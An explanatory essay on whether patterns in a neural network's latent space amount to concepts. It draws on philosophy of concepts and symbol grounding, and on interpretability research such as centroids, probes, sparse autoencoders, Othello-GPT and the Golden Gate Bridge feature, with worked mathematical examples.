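# Whether Patterns in a Neural Network's Latent Space Are Concepts

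## The question and the terms it uses

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs, such as words or pictures, into lists of numbers, which it uses to produce an output. Inputs that people would put in one category often get similar numbers, and researchers commonly call this pattern a "concept". In the older sense used in philosophy and psychology, a concept is a mental category that a thinker can apply to instances and combine with other concepts. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the patterns are concepts in that older sense, and in particular about whether a concept has to be about something in the world and based on experience.

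A text-only model is a language model that has learned from written text, with no images, sound or body. Such a model and a woman who grows lavender might both correctly say what colour lavender is, how it copes with a dry summer, why people put it in drawers with their linen, and whether it smells more like rosemary or petrol. The gardener may still have a good deal that the model lacks. She can find lavender in a flower bed with her eyes shut, she knows what it smells like, and her word for it connects to plants she has cut and dried. She may also think with the category in some way that the model does not. The dispute is about which of these differences matter to having the concept.

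Her right answers are also better evidence than the model's. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, too many for any examiner to check, but *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people misunderstand it in only a limited number of ways. A few good questions are therefore enough to test a person. Someone who can define a haiku accurately, for example, very probably understands what one is. If a language model misunderstands things in ways that people never do, its right answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that it understands.

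Many current systems learn from images as well as text, and some learn from robot movements. The text-only model is useful because it excludes images and robot movements.

### Networks, activations and latent space

A network consists of layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a numerical weight. Each node multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). To set the weights, a training program measures the network's error on a task, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Programmers write this training procedure but not rules for telling one category from another.

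At each layer of a neural network, an input produces one list of numbers, called its activation. Treating these numbers as coordinates makes the activation a point. The network's latent space is the space containing these points between input and output.

Google's *Embeddings*, a teaching module on machine learning, places dishes on two invented scales, one for how much they resemble a sandwich and one for how much they resemble a dessert. A hot dog gets (0.2, –0.5) and an apple strudel gets (0.5, 0.3). On the sandwich scale alone, the two are 0.3 apart. On both scales, the distance is √(0.3² + 0.8²), or about 0.85, which fits the intuition that strudel is not much like a hot dog. Describing borscht requires a third number, for how liquid a dish is.

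Those numbers were chosen by hand. Another page of Google's *Embeddings* shows how a network could learn its own. The task is to guess a diner's fifth favourite food from the other four. The network has one input node for each food, followed by a layer of three nodes. To enter "hot dog", the program sets the hot-dog node to 1 and all the others to 0. Only the three connections leaving that node then contribute to the next layer, so their weights are that layer's activation, (2.98, –0.75, 0). As training adjusts the weights, the point for "hot dog" moves, and foods that are similar for this task end up close together.

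The qualification "for the purposes of the task" matters because cereal and breakfast sausage would probably be close together in a network that suggests dishes by time of day, but far apart in one that separates vegetarian dishes from the rest. Real latent spaces have hundreds of coordinates or more, and a single coordinate rarely has a meaning as plain as "dessert".

Language models apply the same method to text. The program cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list using the surrounding tokens. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next token, then usually train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get nearby points, so distance corresponds only roughly to similarity of meaning. In word2vec,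 an older system that Google uses for illustration, "iii" lies nearer to "iv" than to "third". The position of "lavender" in a text-only model reflects how people write about lavender. Researchers look for categories in such a space as averages of groups of points, or as directions along which the points vary.

### What a concept does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts and says that little else about them is uncontroversial. It is easier to agree on what they ordinarily do. A gardener's concept of lavender lets her sort plants, judging that this grey bush is lavender and the sage next to it is not. It lets her infer that the bush needs sun. It combines with her other concepts, so if she can think that lavender is cheaper than saffron, she can also think that saffron is cheaper than lavender. It also refers to a kind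 of plant, so her thoughts are about all lavender, including the specimens she will never see.

Theorists disagree about which of these jobs makes something a concept. According to Shea's encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (2024), psychologists concentrated on sorting and asked what information people use to do it. They proposed definitions, then prototypes (the properties that members typically have), then a few remembered examples, then small theories of what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. The evidence now suggests that people use several of these, depending on the occasion. Many philosophers instead require that concepts combine freely. Others hold that a concept's meaning is its role in inference and, as Millière and Buckner report, point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. A few theorists hold that concepts are re-enactments of perception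 and movement.

Philosophers whose accounts of concepts start from reference have a good argument for distinguishing reference from sorting. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles will apply the concept wrongly, but this is a mistake about arthritis only if the concept already refers to a disease of the joints. What a thinker applies a concept to can therefore differ from what the concept refers to. Shea's own definition requires both reference and a place in deliberate conscious thought.

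Machine learning researchers have added their own meanings of "concept". *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a hidden variable, such as tense, plurality or sentiment, that helps produce a text and has values people can interpret. This definition does not mention a thinker. In *Potemkin Understanding*, a concept is a set of rules for classifying objects, like the rules that make a poem a haiku. *From Found to Designed* (2026) applies the word to features that researchers recover from trained models, but concedes that these "fall far short of human concepts", which form hierarchies and combine readily to cover new cases. So an engineer who reports that a model has a concept of plurality and a philosopher who denies that it has any concepts may not be contradicting each other.

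### Five notions of grounding

"Grounding" causes similar trouble. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the term prominent in 1990 with the symbol grounding problem, which he illustrated with a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The learner can go from one string of characters to the next indefinitely without finding out what any of them stands for. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same problem for networks that compute with lists of numbers, and they distinguish five relations that writers call grounding:

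- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect to the city.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a representation to the system's own perceptual and motor representations, as when "football" is bound up with the look of a pitch, the sound of a kicked ball and the movement of kicking.
- *Relational grounding* connects a representation to others of its kind. A learner can get "bachelor" from "unmarried" and "male".
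- *Communicative grounding* is the work that speakers do to reach a shared understanding, for example by asking someone to rephrase an ambiguous remark.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, searched a base of rules and facts about blood infections for diagnoses that fitted a patient's symptoms.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding lets the learner connect the dictionary's words to the world. Linking "football" to a stored image of a pitch links one representation to another, but doesn't explain how the image came to be about pitches. How MYCIN's rules came to be about anything also needs explaining. Two speakers can align what they mean only if they already mean something. Relational grounding has a further difficulty: indefinitely many webs of words are internally coherent, so something outside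 the web must explain why a speaker has one that fits this world.

In a reply titled *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) does not accept this division. He agrees that the problem concerns the link between words and their referents, but he takes that link to be a capacity, so "apples" is directly grounded for someone who can recognize and handle apples. Harnad estimates that at least around a thousand words must be grounded directly, and that definitions built from them can supply the rest of a dictionary. On this view, the first words get their referents through the senses and the hands, so sensorimotor and referential grounding cannot be separated for those words.

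The gardener's word "lavender" has all five kinds of grounding. The text-only model clearly has the relational kind, since it is trained to learn how words go together, and its weights hold enough facts that some researchers compare it to a knowledge base. It can ask a user to clarify a question, which is at least the outward form of communicative grounding. It has no perceptual or motor representations of its own to connect to "lavender". The serious disagreement is about referential grounding. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that language models can have it without images or a body.

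### Four questions in one word

Whether a network has the concept of lavender could be any of four questions. The first is about form, and asks whether the latent space contains a pattern that separates lavender from other things and stands in sensible relations to the patterns for sage and purple. The second is about use, and asks whether the system draws on that pattern in anything that amounts to thinking. The third is whether the pattern is about the plant, rather than the word "lavender" or nothing at all. The fourth is whether the concept requires experience, which could mean either sensory contact with the plant or consciously smelling it. A robot with a chemical sensor might detect lavender reliably without the plant smelling of anything to it.

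A pattern can have the right form without affecting what the system does. Researchers often test for form with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. Millière and Buckner stress that a successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. In people, some patterns affect behavior without being available for deliberate thought. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between the sounds /r/ and /l/, and they depend on it to tell words apart. They can sort the sounds without having a concept of /r/ because, as Shea notes, hearing the difference does not require any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought.

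Showing that a model uses a pattern does not settle what the pattern is about, either. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a language model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. The model had evidently been using that information, but it concerned only grammar, not anything outside the text. Finding a correspondence with the outside world would not be enough either, because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns, different models can arrange their points in similar ways without being sensitive to the same property of the input. The handwritten digits in Google's module show how this might happen. A network that takes in images of digits places some narrow sevens next to ones because the shapes are alike. However tidy a cluster of sevens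 in that space is, it could be about the number seven or only about a kind of pen stroke.

A pattern may be about something and still fall well short of being a concept. Certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent the scene when they fire with no edge present, but few people would conclude that such a neuron has the concept of an edge. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, say that having internal states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious, and that a model's content may not line up with human concepts. A state in the text-only model could therefore be about something in the world related to lavender without picking out the category that the gardener has.

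Whether a thinker has experienced a thing is also a separate question. People think about quarks and ancient cities that they know only through books, diagrams and instruments, so a thinker can refer to a thing without having experienced it directly. Harnad would answer that these people understand the books because they grounded enough other words directly. If so, their example doesn't show that a text-only model can refer to things in the same way. Experience also does not guarantee the other abilities. A baby wheeled past a lavender hedge presumably smells it but has no category of lavender to reason with.

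## How a neural network encodes a category

Suppose a researcher gives a language model a thousand sentences about lavender and a thousand about sage, and records the activation each sentence produces at one layer. The activations form two clouds of points in latent space. A cloud's centroid is the average of its points, taken coordinate by coordinate. She can then classify a new sentence with the nearest-centroid rule, which assigns its activation to the category whose centroid is closest.

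### From two centroids to a direction

Let a and b be the two centroids and x the new activation. The activation lies nearer to a than to b exactly when its squared distance to a is the smaller one:

|x − a|² < |x − b|²

Expanding both sides gives

|x|² − 2a·x + |a|² < |x|² − 2b·x + |b|²

Here a·x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |a| is the length of a. The term |x|² appears on both sides and cancels. Rearranging what remains gives

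(a − b)·x > (|a|² − |b|²)/2

The left-hand side measures how far x lies along the direction from b to a, and the right-hand side is a fixed number. Two centroids therefore define a direction and a threshold, and assigning a point to the nearer centroid is the same as checking which side of the threshold it falls on.

If the centroids are a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 3), the difference a − b is (2, −2). Both centroids have a squared length of 10, so the threshold is 0. The point x = (2, 1) has a score of 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, which is above 0, so x belongs with a. The distances give the same result, since x is 1 away from a and √5, or about 2.24, from b.

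The point (10, 9) also scores 2, although it is far from both centroids. The rule uses only one of the ways in which the points differ, and it always returns one of the two categories, even for an unrelated sentence, such as one about petrol.

### Neural collapse

Some image classifiers come to follow the nearest-centroid rule almost exactly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven standard sets of labelled pictures, and kept going long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training pictures. In this late phase four things happened together:

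- The last-layer activations of each category shrank towards their centroid.
- The centroids moved to equal distances from the overall average and as far apart from one another as possible. Three centroids would form an equilateral triangle.
- The weights that the final classifier uses for each category lined up with that category's centroid.
- The classifier's decisions came to match the nearest-centroid rule.

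A category would simply be a point in latent space if all networks did this with everything they processed, but later work found the collapse to be much more limited. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that the activations of training pictures collapsed but those of new pictures did not. In some of their experiments, the last-layer activations of networks with more collapse were also less useful for a different task. That makes sense, since the activations of a layer that puts every dog at one point can't be used to tell the breeds apart.

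Next-token prediction in a language model is a kind of classification, with each token as a category, but Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that it meets none of the four usual conditions for collapse. There should be no more categories than coordinates plus one, but their training stories contained 29,233 different tokens and their widest model had 1,024 coordinates. Categories should have equal numbers of examples, but some tokens are more common than others. Similar inputs should have the same label, but more than half of the story sequences began with "Once upon a time" and only three-quarters of those continued with a comma. Finally, training should continue until the error is close to zero, but developers usually stop long before that.

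Wu and Papyan trained small models of up to 205 million parameters (adjustable weights) and found a partial tendency towards collapse. With larger models and longer training, the points for each token clustered more tightly around their centroid, and the nearest-centroid rule agreed more often with the model's choice, but the classifier's weights did not line up any better with the centroids.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) offers a reason why the collapse stays partial. Abrahao grouped the activations of 14 language models by the token that came next, sorted those tokens into ten broad categories, and measured how much each level contributed to the total variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean). In all but one model, which had unusual centroids, differences between the broad categories accounted for 4–12% of the variance. Differences between tokens in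 the same category accounted for about as much. The other 79–91% was variation among contexts that led to the same token.

Much of that variation probably helps the model predict the next word. The context affects which word of a category fits next, so a model that put all the contexts at one point could not predict well which of those words comes next. Abrahao proved a lower limit on the spread for binary categories and conjectures that it holds in general. The spread is therefore not a sign that training stopped too early.

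Abrahao's measurements also give a reason to distrust tidy clusters. A clustering algorithm will find clusters in almost any cloud of points, so Abrahao ran one on random clouds with the same overall shape as the real ones but no linguistic structure. The real clusters were only 1.1 to 1.75 times better separated than the random ones, whereas earlier comparisons, including Abrahao's own, had suggested factors in the hundreds. A category in a language model looks more like a modest shift shared by many scattered points than a tight cluster.

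### The linear representation hypothesis

Most research on concepts in language models looks for directions in latent space. Its working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent properties of their input, or "features", as such directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

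The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a single word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to "queen", as if the same step led from male words to female ones. This evidence was always patchy, and Lee and colleagues report that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one.

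In the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature a network uses is a direction. The curved features described below are counterexamples. In the weak version, at least some features are directions. This is clearly true, but Lee and colleagues object that hardly anything could refute it, and that finding a direction for one feature is little evidence that another feature has one. For example, in two language models, researchers found directions for relations that texts mention often, such as the one between a country and its capital, but none for the relation between a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers who claim to have found a linear feature state the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the test data.

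A space with 4,000 coordinates has only 4,000 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Under the hypothesis, a model can use these to represent more than 4,000 features by adding up a few feature directions at a time, each multiplied by a strength. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features that can be stored this way and still read off linearly grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Each feature interferes slightly with the readings of the others.

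### Finding a direction with labelled examples

The simplest method is to subtract one centroid from another. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a page by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, gives the example of averaging the activations of several true statements and subtracting the average for similar false ones. The result is the a − b of the derivation above. In a technique called steering, researchers add this vector to the activation of another sentence, which pushes the activation towards the "true" side, and see what happens to the output. They have also made such vectors for sentiment and emotions.

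The examples used to compute a steering vector have to match in everything except the property of interest. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a steering vector as the difference between two representations that differ in a single concept. If the true statements in a set of examples were also shorter than the false ones, the vector would include a component for length.

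Training a probe is the other common method. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A training program adjusts the weights until the probe sorts the labelled examples well. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. For ambition, they had a language model write nearly 12,000 short texts in pairs with similar wording. In one pair, for example, one text announced a plan to reach a million followers and the other only asked that the followers see something. They prompted a second model to check the labels. They then fed the texts to Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, took the activation of the last token at each layer, and trained a probe on 70% of the examples, keeping others for the test.

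A probe with 4,096 weights might learn to recognize ambition on its own, without the model's activations encoding it. To check this, Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on scrambled labels and scrambled inputs, which should make a real effect disappear, and compressed the activations until a probe had fewer than 80 weights. The small probes still did well. The probes performed close to chance on the input to the first layer, where the last token's activation does not yet contain information from the rest of the sentence.

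A high score can still mean little. A probe for lavender may succeed only because the word "lavender" is in the sentence. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could predict from the whole input. The informative number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

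(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score on a small network fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, because the new data contained less information, not because the network had stopped representing the quantity. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the score's share of the range between them went from 78% (0.63/0.81) to 82% (0.31/0.38). Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models and found that the input text alone largely explained some of their results, while others held up.

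Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe's weights and a difference of centroids are different kinds of mathematical object, although both are lists of numbers of the same length and researchers often treat them as interchangeable. Suppose someone measures the second coordinate of the earlier example in units a tenth as large, so that every second number becomes ten times bigger. The difference of centroids changes from (2, −2) to (2, −20), but a probe with weights (2, −2) has to change to (2, −0.2) to give the same answers. The two lists now point in very different directions, even though the network has not changed. A direction that works well for reading a category may therefore work poorly for steering.

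### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and centroids can find only the categories that a researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for feature directions without labels. It learns a long list of directions, usually many more than the latent space has coordinates, and tries to rebuild each activation as a sum of just a few of them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give the quantity that training minimizes. In simplified form, it is

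|x − D·ReLU(E·x)|² + λ × (number of active features)

The matrix E turns the activation x into one strength per feature, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. The matrix D holds the feature directions, which the autoencoder multiplies by their strengths and adds up. The first term is the error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty for each feature in use, and the number λ sets how heavy it is. (Programmers replace the count with a smoother quantity, because training cannot adjust weights gradually to reduce a count.)

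When several combinations of directions would rebuild an activation, the penalty affects which one the autoencoder uses. Suppose the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activation is (2, 2). The autoencoder could use the first two directions at strength 2 each, or the third alone at about 2.83. Both rebuild the activation, but the penalty favours the third. Researchers hope that the shortest description of an activation uses the same parts that the model uses, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. After training, a researcher looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and names the feature.

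### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a network "has" a category varies in strength. Researchers may show that they can decode the category from the network's activations, that a pattern in the activations responds to the category and not to properties that usually occur with it, or that changing the pattern changes the network's behaviour as expected. A 2022 experiment with a board game provided all three kinds of evidence, but a second team had to work out what the category was.

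In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of legal moves. The model received tokens for squares, but no rules or picture of the board. The move it ranked most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorization, the team trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

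Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, while a nonlinear probe, which is itself a small network, misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that such a probe may itself compute the board state. The untrained copy helps check this, because its activations also preserve some information about the moves. Nonlinear probes on the untrained copy misclassified about 26% of squares, so most of the success depended on what the model had learned.

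To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted an activation in small steps until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the edit at every later layer because those layers also use unedited activations from earlier in the game, which could partly undo a single edit. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This evidence is unusually specific because they changed only one square at a time and could work out from the rules which moves the model should predict.

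The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the model instead encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. If mine is +1 and yours is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black. A linear probe can only add weighted numbers, so it cannot compute that product. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes got 62–75% right when the labels were black and white, and 99% when they were mine and yours. Moving the activation along the mine and yours directions changed the predicted moves just as the earlier edits had. Later studies, summarized in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), found that the model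 first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

Unlike Othello-GPT, a toy model with a world of 64 squares, Claude 3 Sonnet was a current commercial model in 2024. That year, researchers at Anthropic, its developer, applied a sparse autoencoder to it and found millions of features. The most famous one responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) goes through the evidence for this feature in a similar order. The feature is sensitive, activating for the bridge's name, descriptions of it in several languages and pictures of it. That alone would also fit a feature for bridges or famous landmarks, but this one is fairly specific. It reaches its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge and responds weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco sights. The feature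 also affects the output. When Anthropic amplified it, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, even answering "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

Beckmann and Queloz take the feature to be a basic form of conceptual understanding, because it brings many different presentations of one thing under a single representation. The feature responds to the bridge across names, languages and pictures, which is good evidence for this basic form. The steering result is weaker evidence than the one from Othello-GPT. Anthropic pushed the feature far beyond the values that ordinary text produces, and the model's repeated references to the bridge show only that the direction leads to talk of the bridge. In Othello-GPT, the researchers changed a square's represented state to another of its normal values, and the model predicted moves that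 were legal on the changed board.

### Faults of sparse autoencoders

Many features are harder to interpret than the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still dispute whether sparse autoencoders find a model's own features. One known fault is splitting, in which an autoencoder given a longer list of directions may replace one feature with several narrower ones, such as lavender in gardens and lavender in soap. The number of "concepts" the model seems to have then depends on how long a list the researcher chose.

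The penalty on active features causes another fault, called absorption. Suppose the list has one direction for plants and another for lavender. Every text about lavender is also about a plant, so the autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by building the "plant" part into its lavender direction and leaving the plant feature off. The plant feature then activates for sage and roses but not for lavender, although the model may represent all of them as plants. Other features fail on new kinds of text or are statistical artefacts. Autoencoders yield some interpretable features even from untrained networks.

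Beckmann and Queloz cite several remedies, including a 2025 method by Bussmann and colleagues that trains short lists of features inside longer ones. Each short list has to rebuild the activation without the rest, so narrower features can't substitute for a general one like "plant". This reduces absorption, but it does not show that the features are the model's own. Showing that still requires intervening on each feature individually. A more modest defence of autoencoders is that they suggest categories nobody would have thought to label, which other methods can then test.

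### Features that are not single directions

Some features do not fit on a line. The days of the week form a cycle, and a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and found that in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days lie in order around a circle, as do the months. A circle needs two coordinates, but Engels and colleagues call a feature truly multidimensional only if it cannot be split into two independent features or two that never occur together. The circle is still linear in a looser sense because it lies in a plane, but a single direction cannot represent it.

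Engels and colleagues then asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, so a well-formed pattern does not guarantee the expected ability. In the two better models, they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

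In Llama-3.1-8B, a point between Monday and Tuesday on the circle does not seem to represent late on Monday. Engels and colleagues had found some support for that reading, since "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested it more thoroughly in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). Adding a clock time moved a day's point by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering the model halfway to the next day changed the hour it predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). An equally strong push along a direction outside the circle, one that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

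Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle in equal steps, starting at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day's centroid and changed quickly between centroids. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They acknowledge that this may not apply to something like colour, because days are already discrete. The experiment does show that a smooth curve through a set of centroids can come from the researcher rather than the model.

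When a quantity really is continuous, a network can encode it along a curve that affects the network's output. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text. The model represents the character count along a curve in its latent space, and interventions on the activations confirmed that it uses this count. Goodfire trained a small network to predict pictures of a car in a valley and found that it encoded the car's position along a curve. Steering along this curve moved the car smoothly over the hills in the predicted pictures, but steering in a straight line between two positions, as a difference of centroids would, produced garbled pictures along the way.

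Curves are also a problem for sparse autoencoders, which approximate them with many separate directions. Goodfire found a surface on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The autoencoder's features for this surface had labels such as words beginning with "Hor" and terms related to Norway, and a reader would not guess from these labels that the surface represents rhyme. Grouping related features, as Engels and colleagues did for the days of the week, can sometimes recover the whole structure.

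Networks that control robots are a good test because researchers can move objects in a simulator and see which changes the pattern tracks. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, which moves a robot arm based on camera images and instructions. Distance to the target is a single number, but the network encodes it along two nearly perpendicular directions, a coarse one for the approach and a fine one for the last 15 centimetres. Erasing either one left the other almost intact.

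The network also has a pattern for the phase of the task: reaching, grasping or placing. In ordinary runs, the three phases are easy to tell apart. But when the researchers froze the arm in the middle of a reach, the decoded phase moved towards "grasp" and the network sent more commands to close the gripper, even though the object was still out of reach. The network's encoding of the phase depended on the arm's motion. In ordinary runs, a pause usually does mean that the arm has arrived, so testing a probe only on those runs would not have revealed this dependence.

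## The average of a category and what its members have in common

The average of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 5, which is not an even number. It is also the average of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so someone who knew only the average could not tell whether the list held even numbers or odd ones. "Divisible by two" is true of all the even numbers and none of the odd ones. Someone who knows this rule can also classify new numbers, including ones nobody has written down, and has a much better claim to the concept of an even number than someone who knows only the average.

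The example works only because it represents each number by its size, so it doesn't show that centroids, which are also averages, can never capture a concept. A network learns its own coordinates, and one of them can be evenness. If the network reads numbers as strings of digits, a single node can compute evenness, with a weight of +1 for a final 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 and −1 for any other final digit.

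Suppose a network gives each number two coordinates, its size and its evenness (+1 for even numbers, −1 for odd ones). The numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 then have the centroid (5, 1), and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have the centroid (5, −1). The first centroid still matches no actual number, because 5 is odd, but the centroids now differ only in evenness, so the nearest-centroid rule sorts every whole number correctly.

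The rule breaks down if the 9 is missing from the examples. The odd centroid moves to (4, −1), and the difference between the centroids becomes (1, 2). A number now counts as even if its size plus twice its evenness is above 4.5. The number 2 scores 4 and counts as odd. The number 7 scores 5 and counts as even, as does every larger number. The network still represents evenness perfectly, but the rule now also depends on size, because the even and odd examples differ in average size. Whether a pattern captures what the members of a category have in common therefore depends on which axes the network has and which of them the rule uses to classify.

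### Kant's common mark

The idea that a concept is what several things have in common has a long history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*, Kant held that a concept is a "common mark", a feature that many things share and through which a thinker knows them. Three mental operations produce it. Comparison makes the thinker aware of how things are alike and how they differ. Reflection lets the thinker grasp that one mark applies to many things, and so think of them together. Abstraction leaves out their differences.

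This account comes mainly from the Jäsche Logic, an 1800 handbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled from Kant's lecture materials. In its best-known example, which may come from a student's notes and not from Kant, someone sees a spruce, a willow and a linden. The trees look different, but each has a trunk, branches and leaves. The observer gets the concept of a tree by attending to these parts and leaving out their size and shape.

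Kant thought that forming a concept takes more than leaving things out. In the philosopher Robert Brandom's English extracts from the handbook, abstraction is only the "negative condition" of a concept and sets its limits, while comparison and reflection produce it. Averaging does not meet even the negative condition, because it replaces the members' different values with another value instead of leaving them out. The average of 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, is 5.

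### Rand's conceptual common denominator

The novelist Ayn Rand was a fierce critic of Kant, but her theory of concepts, from the 1960s, also starts from what things share. In passages of *Introduction to Objectivist Epistemology* that the Ayn Rand Institute reproduces, a child looks at a match, a pencil and a stick, which all have length but differ in how long they are. The child forms the concept of length by keeping the attribute and omitting the measurements. Each thing's length still "must exist in some quantity, but may exist in any quantity". The concept of a table likewise requires a flat, level surface with supports but leaves the height open, whereas an average table would have one particular height.

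Rand adds that a thinker can tell things apart only by an attribute on which they can all be measured. Tables, chairs and beds all have shapes, so a child can distinguish tables by shape. No one could form a concept by distinguishing long objects from green ones, because length and colour have no common unit. Rand calls the shared attribute the "Conceptual Common Denominator". In this example it is shape, and the range of table-like shapes distinguishes tables from chairs and beds.

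The phrase "what they have in common" can refer to either the common denominator or the narrower range within it. Every whole number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by two, and this remainder is the common denominator on which even and odd numbers can be compared. The even numbers share something narrower, a remainder of 0. In the two-coordinate network, the evenness axis corresponds to the common denominator, and one side of the threshold to the narrower range. This is only an analogy, since Rand was not writing about neural networks.

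The analogy fails for the long and green objects. The mathematics of a probe doesn't require its two groups to be comparable in a single respect. A training program given activations for some long objects and some green ones will find a direction that separates them, and the resulting probe might well pass a test on new examples. So a direction that sorts well may mix respects that no thinker would treat as one.

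The philosopher Peter Geach objected to theories of this type in 1957. We experience many features at once, so it is hard to see how a thinker could single out the right one without already having the concept. Gotthelf replies in *Ayn Rand's Theory of Concepts* that Geach was criticizing a cruder account, dating back to John Locke, in which the thinker attends to one feature and ignores the rest. In Rand's account, a child notices that some tables resemble one another and differ from the chairs nearby, and this contrast helps to select the feature. But contrast only narrows the choice. If the tables in a room are also taller than the chairs, a child who has seen only that room might group them by height. The centroids had the same kind of problem because of the missing 9.

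### Categories without a common mark

Many everyday categories may have no feature that all their members share. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that the things we call games have no single feature in common, but are connected by overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, illustrate this with four items that have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with at least one other, but no feature occurs in all four.

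Rosch and Mervis tested whether real categories are like this. They chose 20 items from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each, with 90 seconds per item. Two judges removed attributes that were plainly false and credited items with attributes that students had listed only for other items. In four of the categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 items, and in the other two, none was. Even the universal attributes often did little to distinguish members from non-members. For example, people eat all fruit, but they also eat many other things.

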